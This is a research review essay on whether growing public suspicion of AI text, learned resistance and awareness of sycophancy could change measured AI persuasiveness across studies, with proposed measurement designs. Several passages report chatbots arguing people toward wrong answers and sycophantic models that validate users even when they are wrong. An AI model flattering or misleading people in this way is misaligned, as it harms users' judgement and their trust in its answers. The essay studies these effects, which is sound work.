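Some Amazon reviewers say they suspect AI authorship without being asked about it. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers between 28 February and 7 March 2026. An AI model scored each review for suspicion and flagged 38 (4.4%), although a closer reading showed that two of those did not mention AI authorship.

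Two reviewers accused books of being AI-written when the books were too old to contain chatbot text. One complained in 2024 that a book from 2018 was mostly AI-generated, and the other wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. These readers had noticed something they disliked and called it AI. Of the 36 genuine accusations, seven came with no evidence.

Dibia sampled the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful and deliberately included many one-star reviews, so the 4.4% is not the share of readers who suspect AI. It leaves out readers who suspected AI but liked the book or didn't mention their suspicion.

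Thirteen of the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI contained an accusation of AI authorship, compared with one of 130 for books about American history. Dibia suggests that reading about AI brings AI authorship to mind, but many of the AI books were self-published and may have contained more AI text. If the first explanation is right, a laboratory that changes its topic from rail fares to AI regulation could record more suspicion even if its participants have not become more suspicious in general.

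One week of reviews can't show whether readers accuse authors of using AI more often than they used to. A good way to find out would be to track new reviews of books published before ChatGPT. The text of these books stays the same and every accusation against them is false, so a rising share of accusations would mean that reviewers had become quicker to suspect AI, regardless of how much AI text was on sale. The rise could still come from a change in who writes reviews.

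Participants' AI use needs the same repeated measurement, since Sehgal and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use on Prolific describe only one month in 2026.

### What authorship labels do to persuasion

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of a written message makes it less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). GPT-4o wrote one message for each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of the 1,601 American participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average.

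Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the false human label, though the paper's abstract gives 94.6% for both groups together). Yet the message moved people only 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The labels also didn't detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

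This rules out a large effect, but not one that would matter when comparing models. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of 3 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point gap between the two GPT-4o releases.

Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who had disbelieved their label, and the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.8 points (p = 0.063). This second result is weaker evidence. An AI had written every message, so dropping the people who disbelieved the human label removes suspicious readers from that group, while equally suspicious readers stay in the AI-label group because they believed their label.

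Older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points, so a change in the age mix of the people judging could change a label's effect. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may persuade people regardless of who they think wrote the messages. A personal story might lose more of its persuasive effect once readers learn that no one lived through it.

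Similarly, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a 2025 study by Boissin and others in which conspiracy belief fell whether or not people thought they were talking to an AI.

People can also know that they are talking to an AI without suspecting that it is meant to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the effect of telling them. Participants who were told that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.1 points. This was about 1.8 points less than in the standard version, and the evidence favoured no difference over some difference by about 6.5 to 1. However, the margin of error allows for a difference of up to 6.1 points, which would be a large part of the effect. The study tested a bare announcement, and a warning that explains how the persuasion works may reduce the effect more.

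### Arguing back

Suspicion may even make an AI more persuasive in a conversation. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. In every conversation, a language model argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

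Tomaino's explanation is that participants thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing makes people think of reasons for the view they already hold, which strengthens it, and those who didn't argue lacked this protection.

Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants were given the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when the message was one-way. That fits the result from Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants also read a message and could not reply.

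How far the finding extends is less certain. People may care less about when to exercise than about immigration or taxes, and might argue about politics with anyone, including a chatbot. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants were told in advance whether their partner was a human or a bot, and their opinions changed by similar amounts with both. But each of the four conditions had only 50 people, and the human partners really were human, so differences in what the partners wrote could have cancelled out an effect of what participants believed about them.

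If Tomaino is right, a change in people's idea of AI could change a study's results. Participants might start arguing with chatbots once they have learned, perhaps from warnings about sycophancy, that chatbots give in easily. The same model would then look less persuasive, even if people trusted it as much as before.

Suspicion could also distort a comparison with human persuaders. When a study doesn't tell participants whether a persuader is human or AI, some will mistake a human for an AI. If this makes them argue less, the human will seem more persuasive and the AI's lead will shrink.

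### Ratings and preferences

Labels have a clearer effect when people judge how persuasive an argument would be. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, showed 199 people in Britain arguments written by GPT-4 and varied the stated source. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Topic | "AI-generated" | Ordinary British citizen | AI trained for the field | Human expert |
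|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 71.2 | 57.3 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 62.7 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 66.5 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

The difference between the plain AI label and the ordinary-citizen label was statistically significant for health and finance, but not quite for politics (p = 0.055).

The participants predicted how someone else would react, rather than reporting a change in their own views. For example, they read about a man called Robert who was considering an invented stomach medicine, and guessed how likely he was to take it after seeing the argument. People may expect an AI label to put Robert off and still be persuaded by the same argument themselves, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that labels barely affected attitude change.

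Teigen and colleagues also told participants that the arguments would come from a mixture of sources. Dibia cites research in which people's trust in AI text fell specifically when they believed that only some of what they were reading came from AI. A study that mentions only one source might therefore find a smaller penalty.

An AI label can make some judgments of a message more favorable. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports Tormala and Lu's finding that people were more receptive to a message opposing their view when told it came from an AI. They considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. As people grow more suspicious that a message was written by an AI, their ratings of openness to the other side could therefore rise while their ratings of trust fall.

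Raters who choose between texts may also be reacting to who they think wrote them. Ten of Wang and colleagues' annotators picked their favorite from one human version and two machine versions of a text, or rejected all three. They chose the human text about half the time. They generally preferred it where they could easily identify it, as with Chinese essays, but where identification was harder, as with summaries and Arabic tweets, they chose machine text at least two-thirds of the time.

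Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour writing by other humans once they recognise it. That may be part of the reason, but the flaws that make machine text easy to recognise can also make it worse to read. The annotators found the machine-written essays shallow and disjointed, which is a good reason to prefer the human ones even without knowing who wrote them. For emotional questions, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human answers were unkind. Nobody randomly assigned the labels, so the study can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad writing.

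Familiarity with AI text can also affect win rates between two models. If raters learn to recognise a popular chatbot's style and rate it lower for that, its win rate will fall against a model with a less familiar style. The ranking would then depend partly on which chatbots the raters use at home.

Suspicious raters may also do a better job. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people on Prolific check an AI's attempts to find carbon emissions figures in company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, while those who liked automation accepted more of them. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic trait. If a participant pool grows more sceptical, its raters may find more mistakes in a new model than earlier raters found in an old one, even if both models make the same number.

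### How much a rise in suspicion could explain

In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Within the margin of error, believing that an AI rather than a human wrote the message reduces persuasion by up to 2.9 points. If 61% of people in a later study thought an AI wrote the message, and the extra 30% would all previously have thought a human did, a high estimate of the drop in the average persuasive effect would be 0.30 × 2.9, or about 0.9 points.

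The same rise in suspicion would lower Teigen and colleagues' health ratings by about 4.6 points (0.30 × 15.4). Growing suspicion could therefore plausibly explain a fall in how persuasive people say a text is, but it is a poor explanation for a large fall in how much written messages actually persuade them. Tomaino's experiments suggest that believing the partner is an AI would increase the effect of a live conversation, so suspicion of the source is even less likely to explain a fall there.

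These calculations assume that recognizing AI text unaided has the same effect as reading a label. The effects may differ, because people who discover undisclosed AI use may resent the concealment.

### How to measure suspicion without creating it

Asking people whether their partner is an AI suggests to them that it might be, so the question should come after their final rating of the policy, as it did in Gallegos and colleagues' study. The answer options should include "unsure", since nearly a third of that study's unlabelled group chose it. The question's wording should stay the same in every study. Researchers can separately ask participants whether the partner seemed to be trying to change their minds.

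Researchers can't tell from an answer given at the end of a study whether suspicion caused the result, because a person who wasn't convinced may decide afterwards that the partner must have been a bot. Comparing suspicious participants with trusting ones, or dropping the suspicious ones, would therefore be misleading. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers have to randomly vary what they tell people, as Gallegos and colleagues and Tomaino did.

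Only a random subset of participants needs to answer the question. If 300 of 1,500 participants are asked and 31% of them suspect an AI, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large change between studies, and the other 1,200 finish the study without being asked. If the researchers contact everyone again later, they can also check whether being asked affected people's opinions.

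People who will return should not be in that subset, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues left the question out in 2026. A laboratory in the same position could ask the question only after the final session, or ask a small separate group and not invite its members back. Telling people whether they guessed right is a particular problem, because the Czech participants improved after feedback on fewer than 20 pairs. Anyone told at the debriefing who wrote the text shouldn't take the same test again.

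Attitudes to AI are worth measuring before the experiment, in a separate session. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI and invited them a week later to what looked like an unrelated task. The task can't have influenced this measure of scepticism, and the delay makes the survey less likely to affect how people do the task.

Some studies tell all participants whether their partner is a human or an AI. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* did so because people who discovered halfway through that they were talking to a bot might lose interest. Telling them largely removes differences in what people believe about the source, but people's expectations of AI can still change from year to year.

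The test also needs human-written texts. Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group saw only AI messages, so their 31% could reflect skill at spotting AI, a general readiness to suspect it, or both. Including human texts shows how often people mistake human writing for AI. Texts published before ChatGPT are a safe choice, as long as they match the AI texts in topic and length. In a live study, people who talked to human persuaders can serve as the comparison group.

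Psychologists have a standard way of separating skill from readiness, called signal detection theory. It converts each percentage into z, its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. With H for the share of AI texts that people call AI and F for the share of human texts that they call AI:

- Skill: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Leaning: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

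A d′ of 0 means guessing. c is positive when people lean towards answering "human" and negative when they lean towards "AI". The average rates in Russell and colleagues' first batch give a d′ of about 3.3 for the experts and 0.1 for the others.

In this invented example, a laboratory shows the same stored texts to new participants two years later. The table gives two possible results:

| | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Skill (d′) | Leaning (c) |
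|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Later study, people more suspicious | 70% | 38% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Later study, people more skilled | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

People correctly identify 70% of the AI texts in both versions of the later study. Without the human texts, a laboratory couldn't tell whether people had learned to recognise AI text or had just become more likely to label any text as AI.

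The stored texts have to stay the same, because a new model's texts may be easier or harder to recognise. A laboratory can add some of the new model's texts and calculate their H and d′ separately. If today's participants catch 70% of the old model's texts but only 45% of the new model's, and the human texts are the same for both, the new model's texts are harder to recognise. A laboratory that used only the new model's texts would find that people recognised AI text less often than two years earlier, and might conclude that the public had grown less suspicious.

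## Test whether people have become harder to persuade

Researchers have to test directly whether people have become harder to persuade, because measures of recognition and suspicion can't show this. The hypothesis is that the more often people meet chatbots that are trying to change their minds, the less a given chatbot would persuade them.

The idea that people become harder to persuade rests mainly on the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. It holds that people learn over their lives how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and that they respond differently to a remark once they recognise it as a tactic. A compliment from a shop assistant seems friendly until the customer hears the next customer get the same one. Someone who has had several persuasive conversations with chatbots might notice the same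 confident tone and long lists of statistics each time, and start to discount them. The model doesn't predict that people always resist, since a customer can recognise a sales pitch, think it fair and buy anyway.

This resistance could explain a fall in persuasion between two studies run years apart only if it lasted and carried over to other chatbots and topics. Most of the evidence for it comes from single sessions.

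### The quiz experiment

On 10 February 2025, Liu and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,242 Americans from Prolific. Of the 888 who took the quiz, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 180 worked alone. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers. Some were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the pair had to spend at least two minutes on it. Participants learned the correct answers only at the debriefing.

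The researchers measured compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader had argued for. Someone who ignored the persuader would still give the persuader's answer fairly often. People working alone got 70.2% right, so they would have "complied" about 70% of the time with a persuader arguing for the right answer and about 30% with one arguing for the wrong answer.

| Persuader argued for | Human persuaders | Claude | Expected if people ignored the persuader |
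|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | about 70% |
| The wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | about 30% |

Claude's initial lead of about 13 points shrank because compliance with Claude fell by about 1.0 point per question, while compliance with human persuaders held steady. In a follow-up study, compliance with DeepSeek v3 fell by about 0.8 points per question.

The decline was clear only when the AI argued for wrong answers:

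| Persuader | Change per question, wrong answers | Change per question, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points | −0.45 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 points | −0.43 points (could be chance) |
| Humans | −0.03 points (could be chance) | +0.24 points (could be chance) |

Compliance fell more steeply on Claude's wrong answers than on its right ones, which suggests that people mostly got better at rejecting false arguments. If they had just stopped listening to Claude, compliance could have fallen about as far on right answers (from 88.6% to 70%) as on wrong ones (from 45.7% to 30%). Assuming a linear decline, compliance with wrong answers fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth, not much above the 30% expected if people ignored Claude.

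In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked for moments when a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such a moment to 60.5% after it, and compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. People who know more are more likely to resist confidently and probably follow fewer wrong answers throughout, which could explain part of the drop. But the same would be true of people with human persuaders, whose compliance barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

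Tiredness is a poor explanation for the decline, since people with human partners took an equally long quiz. But Claude's chats were longer, at about 70 words per question against 14 for humans, and may have been more tiring to read. Believing that the partner was an AI doesn't seem to be enough to explain the decline either. About 91% of people paired with Claude recognised it as an AI. But 51% of those paired with a human wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and their compliance with wrong answers didn't decline. The researchers warn that this comparison had little statistical power.

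Repetitive style is another possible explanation, and the one closest to Friestad and Wright's model. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits, and it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's side of each quiz and 3.1 in a human persuader's. However, the share of words that persuaders reused from earlier messages grew faster for humans than for Claude, so repetition can't be the full explanation.

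This decline makes Claude's average lead smaller in a longer quiz. The average question position is 3 in a five-question quiz and 5.5 in a ten-question quiz, so if the lead falls by 1 point per question, it will average 2.5 points lower in the longer quiz. Liu and colleagues used five questions in their pilot, then moved to ten to get more data from each person.

Extending the slope beyond the quiz would put Claude level with human persuaders by the fourteenth question, but the experiment doesn't support that extrapolation. It didn't test whether people were still resisting persuasion the next morning.

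### When people find out that the AI was wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested more directly what people learn from an AI's mistakes. In its first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the model argued only for right answers, only for wrong answers or for an even mix. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of students when it had been right every time, 80% when its record was mixed and 61% when it had been wrong every time.

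In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers. The model persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students in the three groups, so its track record made no difference. Students also did not rely on it any less as the conversations went on, so repeated contact alone had not made them resistant.

The researchers had run these experiments at different times and worried that the students' motivation or attitudes to AI might have changed in between. So in a third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students either to see the correct answers or not. They also made the model's final task harder by having it argue against the correct answer each student was most sure of. Among students who saw the answers, a model with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21%. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could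 be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with the quiz, where people grew more resistant without seeing the correct answers. The most likely explanation is that quiz takers could notice Claude's errors on their own. People got 70% of the quiz questions right without help, but the students got only 49% of the reasoning questions right before talking to the model. Discovering an error seems to affect people's resistance more than the number of conversations they have.

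A bad record may also hurt an AI's influence more than a person's. In a fourth experiment, on Prolific, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while human advisors succeeded 51% and 45% of the time. GPT-5 had more trust to lose, since it won 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for humans.

This is a reason to expect trends to differ by topic. People find out within minutes when a chatbot gives them code that won't run, but they may never find out that an argument they heard about immigration was misleading, so they may have no reason to resist the next one.

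### Five days and four weeks

When the AI is helpful, repeated contact can make people more receptive. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people on Prolific who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the chatbots used personal information about the participant. In every group, people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, felt closer to it and rated it as more competent. With the chatbot that had no personal information, willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08 scale points a day, or about 0.3 points from the first day to the fifth.

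The chatbot gave advice that people had come for rather than arguing against their views, and people reported their own willingness to follow it. The researchers also analysed only people who finished, and 9.75% of the 1,107 who began dropped out. The dropouts can't have caused the rise, because the same people supplied the figures for all five days, but anyone who grew irritated with the chatbot may have left before the irritation showed in their answers.

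*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with repeated debates. In the study, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, keeping the same model and topic throughout. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

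*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed these data and found that people's convictions tended to stay the same from week to week. People who trusted language models more reported more opinion change. The "only" in the title is too strong for this evidence, because there was no control group and people may misjudge how much a conversation has changed them.

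The study also gives little evidence about whether people became more resistant. A conviction that does not change for four weeks could mean that people resisted from the start. The website suggested replies such as asking the model whether it was sure, and the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, so participants were practising debate as well as gaining experience of AI.

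### Training people to resist

Deliberate training can make people harder to persuade, at least for a short time. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans on Prolific to watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they acted as a language model in training. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose between replies. They also saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

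Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated cause or recommended a hotel. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they paid or chose a hotel the chatbot was promoting. The game group had lower odds of being persuaded than the video group (odds ratio 0.58). At that ratio, if half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the game group would be.

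The margin of error runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true benefit could be large or very small. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, which suggests the game did more than make people distrustful. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

People's prior experience with AI did not measurably predict the outcome (odds ratio 0.98 for each step on the scale, with a margin of error from 0.77 to 1.25). Years of everyday chatbot use may therefore teach people little about how chatbots persuade. However, the margin of error is wide enough that people several steps apart on the scale could still differ meaningfully.

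Contrary to the hypothesis, people who reported more experience with persuasion were more likely to be persuaded, with an odds ratio of 1.26 per step. This doesn't prove that the experience weakened their resistance, because people who are easy to persuade would have been persuaded more often in the past.

Lessons about AI at school, news about manipulation or debriefings after other studies could therefore change how easily people are persuaded, even if ordinary chatbot use has no effect. Surveys that record only how often participants use AI would miss these influences.

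### Large effects in 2025 and 2026

If participants had become nearly immune to AI persuasion, the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues should have found small effects. It reports four experiments run between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people in Britain. The first three measured attitudes to ten policies. The debaters among the human persuaders had chosen these policies as the ones they could argue best. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o.

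The table gives effects in percentage points against the neutral chat. The last column adds the two before it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
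| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 |

In a separate analysis of the first two experiments, AI's effect was 13.9 points. During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

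The number of checkable claims explained much of why some persuaders did better than others. The AI made about 37 per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is some evidence against the idea that participants had learned to spot a chatbot's weak arguments.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

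These results rule out that people who sign up for such studies in Britain are nearly immune to persuasion. They may still have become harder to persuade, because an increase in how persuasive models are could hide the change. For example, a model that would have moved people by 18 points in 2024 would still move them by 13.5 points today if they had become a quarter harder to persuade.

The team's 2025 experiments are an imperfect baseline, although they also allowed two to ten exchanges with people in Britain. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random in the main 2025 experiments, but only the most effective one in the 2026 attitude experiments. Conversations averaged 9 minutes in the earlier work and had a median of 14 minutes in the later work. The issues and the control groups also differed. Because of these differences, even the results for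 GPT-4o, which appears in both papers, are not directly comparable.

The adjustment for earlier conversations removes a general drift in ratings, but it doesn't estimate whether persuasion gets weaker. The statistical model predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue, the type of partner and the number of conversations they had already had in the study. Each earlier conversation can raise or lower the predicted rating by a fixed amount, which is the same whether the next partner is persuasive or neutral. To estimate whether persuasion weakens, researchers need an interaction term, which lets the gap between AI and control change with each conversation.

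AI's advantage over humans also held in participants' first sessions, so it didn't depend on people who kept coming back. But some participants may already have talked to persuasive chatbots in other studies, and AI can remain more persuasive than humans even if both have become less persuasive over time.

The researchers found no meaningful differences between the results of the three attitude experiments. This is some evidence that people did not rapidly become harder to persuade over those months, though better models could have offset such a change.

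### Four causes of a smaller effect

Suppose a laboratory reruns the same model with the same procedure two years later, gets a smaller effect, and rules out chatbot-written answers. The people have changed, but "harder to persuade" could still mean several things.

| Cause | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Learned distrust | The effect is smaller even on new topics and after a break of weeks. It falls more for AI than for human persuaders, and most among people who have caught an AI in an error. |
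| Fatigue | The effect falls during a session with any kind of partner and recovers after a rest. Replies get shorter and careless answers more common. |
| Opinions already moved | People start closer to the model's side. The effect is smaller on topics they have discussed before but normal on new ones. |
| Departure of persuadable people | Nobody's response changes. Those who stayed had moved less than those who left from the first session onwards. |

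Learned distrust is the only one of these that matches the original hypothesis. The quiz results partly fit it, because people became less compliant with AI persuaders but not with human ones, and their compliance fell after they had seen through a false argument. There is no evidence that this distrust lasts for weeks or spreads from one model to another.

Fatigue matters most when a later study is longer or its participants take many studies a day. Asking people to rate the same few statements at the start and end of a session can show whether their answers are getting careless. In live studies, the human persuaders could tire too, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that persuaders did not become less effective over a series of conversations.

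Opinions can settle within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their position less often as a chat went on, and from turn 21 they mostly kept the same one. Someone who has already accepted the best arguments has little left to concede, even if they haven't become more resistant. Researchers can test for resistance by having the model argue the opposite side. Someone whose opinion has moved should respond to good arguments for that side, but a distrustful person should resist those too.

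People probably don't become much harder to persuade between studies run months apart. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, only 1.9 points of AI's effect remained. AI's lead over humans was 5 points smaller among people at the 75th percentile of initial agreement than among those at the 25th. If those two groups started 30 points apart in agreement, a remaining shift of 1.9 points would reduce the lead by about 0.3 points. Frequent conversations on the same topic, or a national campaign about it, could have a bigger effect.

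The average effect can fall because persuadable people leave the pool, which is a form of composition change. For example, in a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people, half would move by 14 points and half by 6, so the average effect is 10. Two years later, 300 of the more persuadable half and 100 of the others have left. The average effect among the remaining 600 is 8.7 points, although no individual has changed. If the laboratory reanalyzes its first study using only those 600 people, it will find that they averaged 8.7 then too.

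Dropout could have made the participants in *Talk2AI* seem harder to persuade over time. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four weeks, and the researchers kept 770 of them, or 29% of those who registered. Some of the others may never have started a conversation, but the records include nearly 2,000 conversations by people who didn't finish. Comparing their first-week answers with those of the finishers would show whether the people who left had reported more opinion change.

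If a pushy chatbot drives away people who dislike being persuaded, the people left in the persuaded group will no longer match those left in the control group. Researchers should check that both groups lose people at similar rates and that those who leave each group had similar starting views.

No single personality trait can identify in advance who is persuadable. In Carrillo and colleagues' analysis, where participants discussed social issues, people who enjoy demanding thinking reported more opinion change. In the experiments with consistently wrong assistants, where participants solved problems, such people were the best at resisting. A pool that lost them might therefore become harder to persuade about social issues and easier to persuade when solving problems.

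The most convincing test of learned distrust would randomly assign people's early experience with AI persuasion. Researchers could give a random half of 2,000 newcomers three persuasive conversations with an AI and the other half three neutral ones. A month later, they would randomly assign everyone to a persuasive or neutral conversation with the same model on a new topic. The break would remove fatigue, and the new topic would avoid opinions that the earlier conversations had already changed. Random assignment would make the two halves comparable, provided that similar people returned from each.

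If all 2,000 participants came back and individual shifts had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the persuasive effects in the newcomers and the experienced group would have a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The test would easily detect a loss of 5 points but would probably miss a loss of 1 point. Comparing newcomers with people who already have experience would be cheaper, but those people chose to get that experience, and the people it put off have already left.

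## Track flattery when people learn to recognise it

Researchers can measure persuasion even when people don't notice it. Flattery is harder to track because the person being flattered is usually also the judge. If a chatbot tells someone they handled a quarrel well, they may decide that it is flattering them or that it is right, and the better the flattery works, the more likely they are to decide that the chatbot is right.

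The judges also learned to recognise flattery while researchers were measuring it. Complaints about "sycophancy" spread from research papers to ordinary users during 2025, and by 2026 American legislators were considering warning labels for chatbots. If a new model gets a higher flattery score than an old one, it may flatter more, or the judges may have become better at noticing flattery.

### How users learned to spot flattery

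In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Because users' approval had helped to cause the problem, their high ratings were no evidence that the model was free of flattery.

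Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people discussed flattery by AI on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from 54,014 users. Some users had learned to recognise stock openings such as "Perfect" and "Excellent". Others tested ChatGPT by proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be someone else or giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

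The data can't show that users' awareness is growing, as the researchers describe it, because all the posts date from after the withdrawal and the researchers didn't compare earlier months with later ones. They estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about flattery and 9.5% negative ones. These figures come from automatic word counts, and the search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", so much of the material may have been unrelated to flattery.

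The posts are more useful for showing what experience people might bring to a study. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that make ChatGPT less flattering. Someone who has used them may find an ordinary chatbot excessively flattering. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the answer, and might not remember any flattery. Experience could therefore raise or lower the flattery scores people give.

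Users' memories are a poor substitute for stored answers. One person recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April. The person may have been thinking of an earlier version.

People also seem to notice praise more easily than undeserved agreement. Bo and colleagues had 24 students debug machine-learning models with two chatbots designed to be similar, except that one went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% said they noticed no difference, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. This is a small study of novices, who often couldn't have known that the chatbot was agreeing with a mistake. By contrast, the Reddit users who caught ChatGPT out usually tested it on something they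 already knew.

A developer could therefore lower a model's flattery score by deleting "Excellent question!" from the start of each answer, even if the model is no more willing to disagree.

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 Americans on Prolific what downsides they saw in AI (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). From a list of options, 456 people (30%) chose sycophancy and 513 (34%) chose flattery. A laboratory can track awareness by asking the same question each year and checking whether these shares rise.

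### What a warning changed

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested what happens when people are told about sycophancy. They recruited 2,800 people on Prolific and analysed 2,610. Each person described a real conflict from their own life to a chatbot and exchanged eight messages with it. The chatbot was always the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed:

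- no banner
- a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. The researchers report differences as Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, is expressed in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small.

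Stating only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference to anything. The table compares the two fuller warnings with no banner.

| Measure | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (such as honesty and integrity) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (such as dependability) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
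| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The warning that mentioned harms also lowered ratings of the answers' quality (d = −0.14). Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly through those feelings, which would explain why knowing about it gives little protection. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that the flattery affects them personally.

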